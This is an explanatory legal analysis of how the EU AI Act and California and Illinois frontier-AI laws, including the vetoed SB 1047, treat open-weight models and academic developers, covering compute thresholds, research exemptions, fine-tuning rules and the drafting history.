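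A provider could also argue that its model is safe despite having high-impact capabilities, though lawyers may disagree about this argument. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) maintains that Article 51 requires a model to present an actual systemic risk as well as being highly capable, so a top model with near-perfect safeguards could fall outside the class. The Commission rejects safeguards as a reason for reclassifying a model. It holds that the risk remains and the provider has to keep managing it, though safeguards can help the provider meet its duties. The Commission's reading is more practical, because otherwise a provider could escape supervision by pointing to safeguards that only supervision can check. The dispute also matters less for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

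### What systemic-risk providers must do

Article 55 adds four duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it behave dangerously). It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

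An open-weight developer can carry out the evaluation much as a closed one does. The other duties are harder to meet, because the Act calls for providers to keep managing risk for as long as the model is in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or change the model, but a developer that has published the weights can do none of this to copies on other people's machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. Most mitigation therefore has to happen before release, and in some cases withholding the weights may be the only adequate measure. Neither the Act nor the guidelines forbid publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model.

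The class also leaves out some models that may be dangerous. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model, could make biological weapons easier to develop. The Commission would have to treat ESM3 as a general-purpose model before it could bring it under Article 55. The paper finds that this does not seem possible under the current rules, partly because the Act is ambiguous and partly because the guidelines interpret the term narrowly. The guidelines focus on language, images and video, which helps explain why a specialised scientific model is a poor fit. Universities are at least as likely to build such models as to train a frontier chatbot, so this gap may do more than the open-source exemption to keep academic work outside the safety duties.

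### People who modify an open model

Anyone who downloads open weights may train them further, and the Act does not specify when that person becomes a provider. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that they become the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Apertus took 6.7 × 10^24 operations to train, so the limit for modifying it is about 2.2 × 10^24. That is probably more than Olmo 3's entire training took, so ordinary fine-tuning by a university department falls far below it. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, making the limit about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

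The second figure is only about one two-hundredth of Apertus's compute, so some academic groups could reach it. Later users avoid this problem if the developer publishes its compute figures along with the weights. Even without those figures, they can usually estimate the compute from the weights and token count.

A modifier who crosses the one-third threshold has lighter duties than someone who trains a model from scratch, because the documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties.

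A developer who modifies an ordinary open model can also push it into the systemic-risk class, because the Commission adds the computing used to train the original weights to the new total. A group that continued training Apertus would need about 3.3 × 10^24 further operations, half as much as the original run, to bring the total to 10^25. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications today are large enough to meet the one-third criterion and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

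When several institutions build a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the consortium itself can be. Hosting a model that someone else uploaded does not make a site its provider. A loose project like BigScience would benefit from deciding early which member will take on the provider's duties.

### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the transparency chapter exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk. The Commission considers the safety chapter relevant only to the few providers of systemic-risk models. A university with an open model below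 the threshold would therefore mainly use the copyright chapter.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies security measures against theft only until the provider publishes the model's weights, after which there is nothing left to steal. It also exempts a closed model from those measures if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download. This second exemption is a version of the marginal-risk argument, which the American state laws leave little room for, but it relaxes only the security measures.

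Open weights can also help a provider avoid an outside evaluation. The chapter normally requires independent evaluators, but the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the Code. The provider has to compare the models' benchmark results and characteristics such as architecture, and it can usually get that information only for its own models or for models with open weights. A university could in principle rely on an earlier open model, but only after another provider had taken that model through the whole process.

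*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release, so the Code encourages safeguards beforehand, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. This advice is sensible but does not settle how much testing is enough before an irreversible release.

Smaller signatories get modest help. They may ask the AI Office for support with evaluations, and any provider that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator may go without one. But the categories for small and medium-sized signatories describe businesses, so a large public university fits them badly.

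Mistral AI, a French company known for its open-weight models, is on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code. The list does not include Meta, the large Chinese developers, the Allen Institute, or the universities behind Apertus and K2-V2. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta would refuse to sign. A provider that hasn't signed must explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. A university would have to weigh the work of answering them against the work of following the Code.

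### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. A withdrawal order would do little about weights that people had already copied. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, roughly the cost of renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations.

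The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act. The Commission must raise or otherwise adjust it when technical progress makes this necessary.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th. Mondaq describes two sets. One concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and went to developers including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

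Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, several of which publish their weights. It links the figure of more than 30 to questions about safety and security, whereas Mondaq links it to the missing summaries. A request does not mean a company has broken the law. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell from the requests whether the AI Office has questioned an open-weight developer, or whether any such developer has notified it of a systemic-risk model. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection, and that list should eventually answer the second question.

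If Mondaq's account is right, the larger set of requests concerned the duty to publish a training summary, from which open-source providers have never been exempt. A developer that publishes its weights but no summary can receive such a request just as a closed developer can. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This includes the developers of BLOOM and OLMo 2 if their releases count as commercial.

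## The EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research

A university's model that is too large for the open-source exemption may still fall outside the AI Act entirely if the university developed it and uses it only for science. Publishing the model complicates this, because scientists usually see publication as part of the research, but the law may treat it as putting a product on the market.

The final Act has several overlapping research exemptions, which lawmakers added during the negotiations. Alina Wernick and Kristof Meding of the University of Tübingen point out in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that the Commission did not review the law's effect on academic research when it proposed the Act in 2021, and that critics complained that early drafts had no research exemption.

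| Provision | What it leaves out | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development | Binding |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions | Binding |
| Article 3(63) | Models in use for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which do not count as general-purpose models | Binding |
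| Recital 97 | The same models as Article 3(63), but only if research, development and prototyping are their sole purpose | Guides interpretation |
| Recital 109 | People who develop or use general-purpose models for non-professional or scientific research purposes | Guides interpretation |

Article 2(6) exempts a model for as long as its purpose stays scientific, while Article 2(8) exempts an activity, and only until launch. A company preparing a commercial product can rely on Article 2(8) as much as a university can.

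The research clause in Article 3(63) seems to repeat Article 2(8), and *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) remarks that the Act excludes these models a second time "for some reason". Wernick and Meding suggest that general-purpose models may have a separate set of exceptions, since Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to "AI models" without mentioning general-purpose ones. If so, a university with a large language model cannot safely rely on Article 2(6). It has only the clause in Article 3(63), which no longer applies once the model is placed on the market, and the recitals, which are not binding. But the ordinary meaning of "AI models" surely includes general-purpose ones, and Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) applies Article 2(6) to them.

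Recital 109 has the broadest exemption of these texts. It would exempt anyone who develops *or* uses a model for science, while Article 2(6) requires both. If a consortium trained a model for general public use but then let only scientists work with it, the recital would cover the consortium but the article would not, because it had not developed the model specifically for science. Pistillo concludes that the article prevails, citing decisions in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a recital can help a court interpret a rule but cannot override it.

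### Scientific and product-oriented research

The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 (AI Act Explorer, artificialintelligenceact.eu) contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the result goes on the market or into service. Under the recital, any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act, so a commercial chatbot is still regulated when a laboratory subscribes to it.

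Pistillo distinguishes scientific research from product development by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also treats research more lightly. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Scaling up a production process or looking for uses for the substance is product-oriented. Pistillo takes two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose. His examples of AI research that would pass both are "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, to study the fault) and reverse-engineering how a network works inside. Research that aims to make models more capable, or their training more efficient, would count as product-oriented.

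A large public training run fits neither test well. Weeks on a national supercomputer are hard to call laboratory scale, and much academic machine learning research aims to produce better models, even when nobody plans to sell them. But one tonne a year has no obvious equivalent in AI, and a court could just as well borrow from the EU's data protection regulation. Under one of its recitals, scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research.

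Pistillo's main concern is whether companies can keep their most capable models outside the Act by using them only internally, for instance to automate AI research. A narrow definition of scientific research would stop companies from claiming the exemption for that work, but it would also apply to universities, which would lose some of their protection.

### A consortium's model from training to release

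Suppose that several universities and a public computing centre train a successor to Apertus with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the systemic-risk threshold.

During training, the model is not on the market, so Article 2(8) exempts the work and Article 3(63) keeps the model out of the general-purpose category. Article 2(6) applies only if the consortium is developing the model solely for science. If the grant application promises a tool for businesses and public offices, the model fails that test from the first day, and the consortium would have to rely on the other two provisions, which stop applying once the model is placed on the market.

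A consortium that intends to publish its model has a practical reason to act as though the Act already applied. The Commission expects early notification, and the Code of Practice, as Pistillo notes, asks providers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A team that starts its risk assessment only at release will have missed the chance to change the model's training.

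Next, the consortium's own researchers study the finished model's internal workings, test it for dangerous capabilities and write papers. On most readings the model still passes the sole-purpose test, and nobody has placed it on the market.

The model could lose the exemption without leaving the campus. If a university hospital in the consortium used the model to summarise patient records, science would no longer be its only purpose. The hospital would also be "putting into service" an AI system, which the Act defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. Under Recital 97, a model that its provider builds into such a system counts as being on the market. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Summarising patient records would probably fail both conditions.

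The consortium then gives copies of the weights to partner laboratories. Wernick and Meding read Article 2(6) as covering direct use by a research collaborator, so giving the weights to named academic groups for agreed experiments should be exempt. Such sharing is also hard to describe as supply on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The exemption is less certain if one of the partners is a company, because its staff may use what they learn to develop products. Wernick and Meding warn that researchers in such partnerships will find it hard to foresee when they have gone beyond the exemption. A written agreement limiting the partners to scientific use would help to show the consortium's purpose, though it could not guarantee how the partners behave.

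Finally, the consortium posts the weights for anyone to download. It may still have scientific motives, but it has supplied the model to people who will use it for customer service, software development and other purposes the licence permits. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in 2023, in a passage that Pistillo quotes, that a public release probably does not have science as its "sole purpose". Wernick and Meding conclude that the exemption does not cover publication at all, because Article 2(6) mentions developing a model and putting it into service but not placing it on the market.

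A research-only licence would somewhat strengthen the consortium's case, and the consortium would not lose an open-source exemption by using one, because none applies to a model this size. Wernick and Meding consider this approach but doubt that stating a scientific purpose is enough to exempt a general-purpose model.

If Article 2(6) no longer applies, the consortium's remaining defence is that it never placed the model on the market. Articles 2(8) and 3(63) and the duties themselves all depend on whether it did.

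### Whether a free upload is a commercial activity

The Act defines placing on the market as first "making available" a model on the EU market. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. A free release can therefore count, but only if it is part of a commercial activity, a term the Act does not define.

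The European Commission reads market placement broadly. As Pistillo observes, its guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of market placement. They contain no general exception for universities. The Commission adopted a higher compute threshold with small research models in mind, but this does not help a consortium training a model with 10^25 FLOP. Still, the guidelines leave each case to be judged on its facts. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, calls their clarifications on market placement useful but "not in themselves sufficient".

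The open-source exemption gives some support to the broad reading. Even developers that make no money from their models keep some duties under it, so lawmakers must have thought that a free, unmonetised model could still be on the market. That makes sense for a company that gives a model away to attract customers to its other services, but it does not show that lawmakers thought the same of a university with nothing to sell.

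The contrary reading relies on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, which defines commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Nonprofits can operate in such a context, depending on how regularly they supply the product, what kind of product it is and what they intend. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists does not count as commercial activity. A university that posts one model alongside a scientific paper, with no customers and no plan for any, can reasonably claim to be outside a business context.

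Other EU legislation is more explicit about free software. The 2024 Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm from defective products. One of its recitals states that nonprofit organisations supplying free and open-source software should not be treated as acting in a business-related context, unless they supply it in the course of a commercial activity. The supply is commercial if the organisation charges a price, or if it takes personal data in return and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

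Lawyers can use this recital to argue either side. It suggests what "commercial activity" ordinarily means in EU product law, and under that meaning a free university release would fall outside the AI Act. But the EU adopted the directive only months after the Act, so EU legislators evidently knew how to write a rule for nonprofit open-source software, and they put no such rule in the Act.

Wernick and Meding favour the broad reading, in which "commercial" covers professional activity in general, although they dislike its effect on science. They argue that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and that its definition of a provider includes public authorities. They add that many high-risk AI systems belong to public administration, so a narrow reading would defeat the Act's purpose.

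The last of these arguments is weaker for general-purpose models than for finished systems. A public authority that builds a system to assess benefit claims comes under the Act by putting it into service, which does not require commercial activity under the Act's definition. The Act can therefore reach public administration without a broad reading of "commercial". General-purpose models become subject to their duties only when they are placed on the market, which does require commercial activity. Recital 109 also counts against the broad reading for these models. It cannot override an article, but a court may use it to interpret an unclear term, and it plainly favours scientists.

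On balance, the contrary reading is convincing for a single release by a university without commercial partners, but less so for the consortium. A training run that costs millions of dollars differs considerably from a hobbyist's occasional gift. Public sponsors of models this size often hope that local firms will build on them, and releasing successive versions would look like regular supply. If the consortium also arranged for companies to host the model, a regulator could reasonably call the context business-related.

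If the upload is commercial, the consortium must meet the full set of systemic-risk duties unless it can persuade the Commission that its model is well behind the frontier. Otherwise, it has no duties under the general-purpose rules, not even to have a copyright policy, although the weights are just as widely available.

### The missing guidance

In its Digital Omnibus, a late 2025 proposal to simplify the Act, the European Commission acknowledged that researchers needed guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8). According to Wernick and Meding, it did so mainly because of the needs of medical AI research. A later Commission page on its plans for 2026 also records requests for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice.

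No such guidance appears to have been published by early October 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* page links to guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system but not to this guidance, though one web page is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Wernick and Meding want the Commission to explain when academic publication triggers the Act's duties, and whether a licence or disclaimer limiting a model to scientific use has any effect. Guidance written with hospitals in mind might not answer either question for a language model.

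Wernick and Meding think universities are unlikely to face enforcement, but they expect the uncertainty to affect behaviour anyway. University lawyers tend to advise against publishing when the rules are unclear. Researchers also get conflicting signals from two of the main machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS encourages them to release code and models with their papers, while ICML's ethics rules require them to comply with the Act.

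## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the dispute over open models and universities

European lawmakers wrote exemptions to protect research, but California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, had none for universities or open models. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill in February 2024, relied on a spending threshold to exclude academic projects. Even so, some of the bill's best-known opponents were academics, who feared that its duties would one day apply to universities and that companies would stop publishing the models their students used.

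### A cost floor in place of an exemption

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It required developers to write a safety protocol before training, test the model before using or releasing it, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from weapons such as biological or nuclear ones; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human supervision; or other harms of comparable severity.

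Early versions of the bill had no cost condition. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. A university that found a way to train a very strong model cheaply would have met the benchmark test. Wiener then announced the $100 million floor, telling reporters that he was "not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. By 5 June, the text included the floor and no longer included the benchmark test.

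At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so it would have met both the computing and cost conditions for coverage. If the rental price fell below about $1.40, the same run would have cost less than $100 million and would not have been covered. The $100 million threshold would have risen only with consumer prices, so as computing became cheaper, developers could have trained larger models without being covered. A university several years behind the leading companies would have had a good chance of not being covered.

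The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a drawback of that protection. If models trained with 10^26 operations proved dangerous after they had become cheaper to train, only the legislature could bring them back under the law.

For the floor, the bill also valued computing at average market prices, regardless of what the developer had paid. A team with free computing time on a public supercomputer, like the one that built Apertus, would have had to value that time at commercial rates. Money from a foundation or a research ministry counted the same as money from investors.

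Until June, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" from the bill by giving reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capability, for instance because it would perform worse than a model that plainly had none. A university training models well behind the frontier might have qualified. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to make this judgment before the model existed. The committee's analysts also found the timing confusing, and they thought it made little sense to exempt some models entirely from a bill that treated every model above the threshold as inherently risky. The committee removed the exemption, so coverage then depended only on compute and cost.

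### Public universities and the definition of "person"

The bill defined a developer as a "person" that trains a covered model. Its list of persons includes individuals, companies, corporations, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". This clearly covers private universities such as Stanford, but it may exclude public ones such as the University of California, because the word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental.

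Some arguments support reading the bill to cover public universities. The Regents, who govern the University of California, are legally a corporation, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. Its public computing provisions named the university, but it did not expressly exempt the university from a developer's duties. Excluding public universities is still the more natural reading, though the result would have been arbitrary. Stanford would have needed a safety protocol and yearly audits for a model that Berkeley could have trained without either. In a joint project, the bill would have applied to at least the private partner.

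The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers using enough computing to train a covered model. Few academic centres would have been large enough for this rule to apply, because the threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, about nine times that of Alps, the Swiss machine used to train Apertus.

### Copies and derivatives outside the developer's control

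Open developers mainly feared two provisions, one on shutting models down and one on responsibility for other people's modifications. Both provisions changed a good deal. Legislators amended the bill ten times between 20 March and 22 August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

| Version | Models covered | When fine-tuning creates a new developer | Shutdown duty | Standard |
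|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Above 10^26 operations, or similar performance | No clear line | All copies and derivatives | Rule out hazardous capabilities or adopt safeguards |
| 5 June | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 25% of the original compute | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster, with an exception for standard licences | Reasonable assurance |
| 20 June | Same | At 3 × 10^25 operations | The model, and derivatives the developer controls | Reasonable assurance |
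| 3 September (final) | Same | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million | Only copies and derivatives the developer controls | Reasonable care |

The spring version required a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities to be able to shut down every copy of its model and every derivative. Nobody can do that once strangers have downloaded the weights, so the duty would in effect have forbidden open release of such a model. The duty reached this far because it covered devices in the possession of "a person", a phrase Zvi quotes in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* and which could mean anyone. The June text replaced "a person" with the original developer and operators of computing clusters, which Zvi believed was the intended meaning all along.

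MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes a further exception in that text for models under licences that are not granted case by case, such as ordinary open licences. The Chamber of Commerce found the exception hard to interpret, and the Assembly committee replaced it with a simpler test of control. The committee's analysts explained that a developer could build the shutdown mechanism into its hardware without changing the model. The committee's wording applied the shutdown duty to derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer", but it set no such condition for the covered model itself, which the final text did.

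Deciding who was responsible for derivative models was harder. Under the 5 June text, someone who fine-tuned a model with more than a quarter of its original compute had made a new model. The committee replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, below which the original developer remained responsible. The committee's analysts doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much retraining, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible". They compared leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (about one 65-millionth as many), start to change a model's behaviour.

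In August, Wiener added the $10 million condition. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer. At the rental price used above, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so at first the condition would have exempted no one whom the compute threshold didn't already exempt. It would have protected small fine-tuners later, because from 2027 a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the dollar figure. Developers would also have had to count only their own fine-tuning, unlike under the EU's rules.

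These changes protected the people who adapt open models, including nearly all academic groups. They did much less for whoever publishes the original.

### CalCompute and the shortage of academic computing

The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, to address the gap between universities and companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts illustrated that gap with a *Washington Post* report that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 graphics chips while Meta was aiming for 350,000. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models and academia produced three. The report quoted Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, on how far the public sector lagged. Li came out against the bill four months later.

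CalCompute was the least disputed part of SB 1047. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, praised CalCompute. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, worried that a cluster built with private donations would depend on the companies the state was trying to regulate.

Wiener's first plan put the cluster in the state's Department of Technology. In June he promised the Assembly committee that he would move it to the university system, and the August amendments directed planners to place it within the University of California if possible. The final bill set up a 14-person consortium to design the cluster and report by January 2026, but did not create the cluster itself. That section would take effect only if a later budget funded it, whereas the safety duties did not depend on such funding.

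### The opponents' case and the replies

Li set out her objections on 6 August in a commentary for *Fortune*. She argued that the bill would hold developers liable for misuse of their models even though they cannot predict every use. She also argued that programmers would hesitate to build on models that somebody might switch off. She acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, but said they would cross it if governments invested in public AI as she wanted.

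Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, replied nine days later in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped place. He pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, an exception written so that open-source developers could comply. Marcus made the same correction in *Dear Fei-Fei*. They were right on this point, and Li's criticism was largely out of date because the June amendments had already removed most of the problem.

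Bengio wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He thought a democratic process should decide when the risks of releasing such a model outweigh the benefits. He cited an open model that people were already using to generate child sexual abuse material and that its developer could no longer recall.

Li's prediction about academia is harder to dismiss, because a public project that spent $100 million on computing would have faced the same duties as a company, at least if a private university ran it. Bengio doesn't address this directly in his article, but his argument implies that public funding doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

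She also objected to the bill's effect on open-weight models, which students learn by studying but mostly cannot train themselves. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports opponents' fear that companies such as Meta would close their models to reduce liability. A university exemption would not have addressed this fear, because companies would decide whether to close their models.

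University of California researchers made a broader protest in *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter with 228 signatories led by the Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez. It warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and chill investment and small business. This warning is nearly identical to a sentence in an open letter from the venture capital firm a16z, which Fortune (2024) quoted in July. On that point the professors' letter adds no separate academic argument to the investors' case, though the similarity does not make their concern insincere. At an August news conference, which Fortune (2024) covered, Wiener maintained that this was a "light-touch bill" that would not impede innovation.

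Other prominent academics supported him. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts quote Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, calling the bill "a very sensible approach" to balancing AI's promise and risks. Hinton was speaking about the dangers of powerful systems in general and did not address open weights or university research. He made the statement when the bill still contained the broad shutdown duty.

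Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed the bill. In a letter to the speaker of California's Assembly, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, House members called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and argued that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were badly underdeveloped. Wiener had already responded to a version of this complaint in April, when he told the Senate committee that nobody could yet specify all the appropriate guidelines, so the bill left room for them to develop. The August amendments added more flexibility by letting developers decide on specific tests after training. This avoids locking immature methods into law, but it leaves developers unsure how much testing is enough. That uncertainty would probably affect a university with no compliance department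 more than a large company.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities launched by IBM and Meta, argued that the bill "severely penalizes responsible open-source development" even though it did not single out open models. The Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* adds that published weights help outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener answered that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risk before release without unduly burdening open projects, and that the fine-tuning threshold and the test of control came from the open-source community's own concerns. The Assembly committee's analysts assured open-source developers that they could "rest easy" about kill switches, which was correct but covered only the shutdown duty.

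### Reasonable care and weights that others can retrain

Whether a developer could publish a covered model's weights depended mostly on the safety standard. The June text required the developer's safety protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model, or a derivative, that posed an unreasonable risk. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* treats this as the most important requirement Meta would face. The standard concerned outcomes, and a developer that publishes its weights has little control over what others do with them. The August amendments replaced it with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which concerns the developer's conduct.

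A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, and a developer could have done well on all of them and still published its weights.

After the change, the bill still required developers' tests to account for later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Its ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm also applied to derivatives. Following careful procedures would not have justified a release if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

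If a university had tested a covered model by fine-tuning it on virology and cyberattack data, as a malicious user might, and found that it still gave no serious help with either, publishing the weights would very likely have been lawful under SB 1047. But if the model contained the knowledge to make a pathogen more dangerous and had only been trained to refuse such requests, the university could hardly have called those refusals an adequate safeguard, because experiments have shown that fine-tuning can remove them cheaply. It would have had to remove the knowledge itself, perhaps by filtering the training data, or keep the weights private.

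The bill allowed some defences based on marginal risk. Harm counted only if the developer's work had caused or "materially enabled" it. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than a covered model. An older open model below the thresholds would have qualified as such a source. The later state laws do not allow this comparison with another model.

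The critics had a point about models with inconclusive test results, which fall between these two cases. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that compliance would remain "a significant burden" for open-source developers even after the amendments. One reason is that the developer would have had to submit a statement of compliance every year while its model remained available to the public. Published weights stay available indefinitely, so this duty could have continued long after a university's grant ran out. A "chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer" would have had to sign the statement, which would have been awkward for a research consortium.

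The bill allowed fines only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the market cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For any covered model, those maximums came to at least $10 million and $30 million. Even a small chance of such a fine could have deterred a nonprofit from publishing.

Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer could have exercised reasonable care and still published a model's weights, provided the model was safe enough after retraining. Opponents who called that version a ban on open models were wrong. But the bill would have stopped some open releases of models that a company could lawfully have offered as a monitored online service, whether the developer was Meta or a university.

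### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Foley & Lardner, 2024). In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people were using a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

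Newsom mainly criticised the bill for using size and cost to decide coverage, the criteria that had kept academic projects out. He did not base the veto on open weights or on the burden for universities. A law that followed his reasoning might regulate small specialised models, including biological ones, which universities can afford to train. Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the floor on training cost with a test of the developer's revenue.

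## California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, which have no university exemption

A private university or nonprofit that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has the same duties in California and Illinois as a company with the same revenue. Neither state's definition of a developer mentions academic status, nonprofit status or open licences. Most of the Illinois text matches SB 53. The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

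### Duties above and below the revenue line

Four duties apply to every frontier developer, and the rest apply only to those with revenues above $500 million. The table is based on the enacted texts of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
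|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and its management | Also about following their own framework |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation, and notice of rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
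| Published safety framework, reviewed yearly | No | Yes (Illinois from 2028) |
| Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Yearly disclosure statement and fee | No | Illinois only, from 2027 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | Illinois only, from 2028 |

The basic duties would add little to a university's work. A model card that contains the required facts counts as the transparency report, and academic teams usually publish most of those facts already. The rule on false statements exempts those made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

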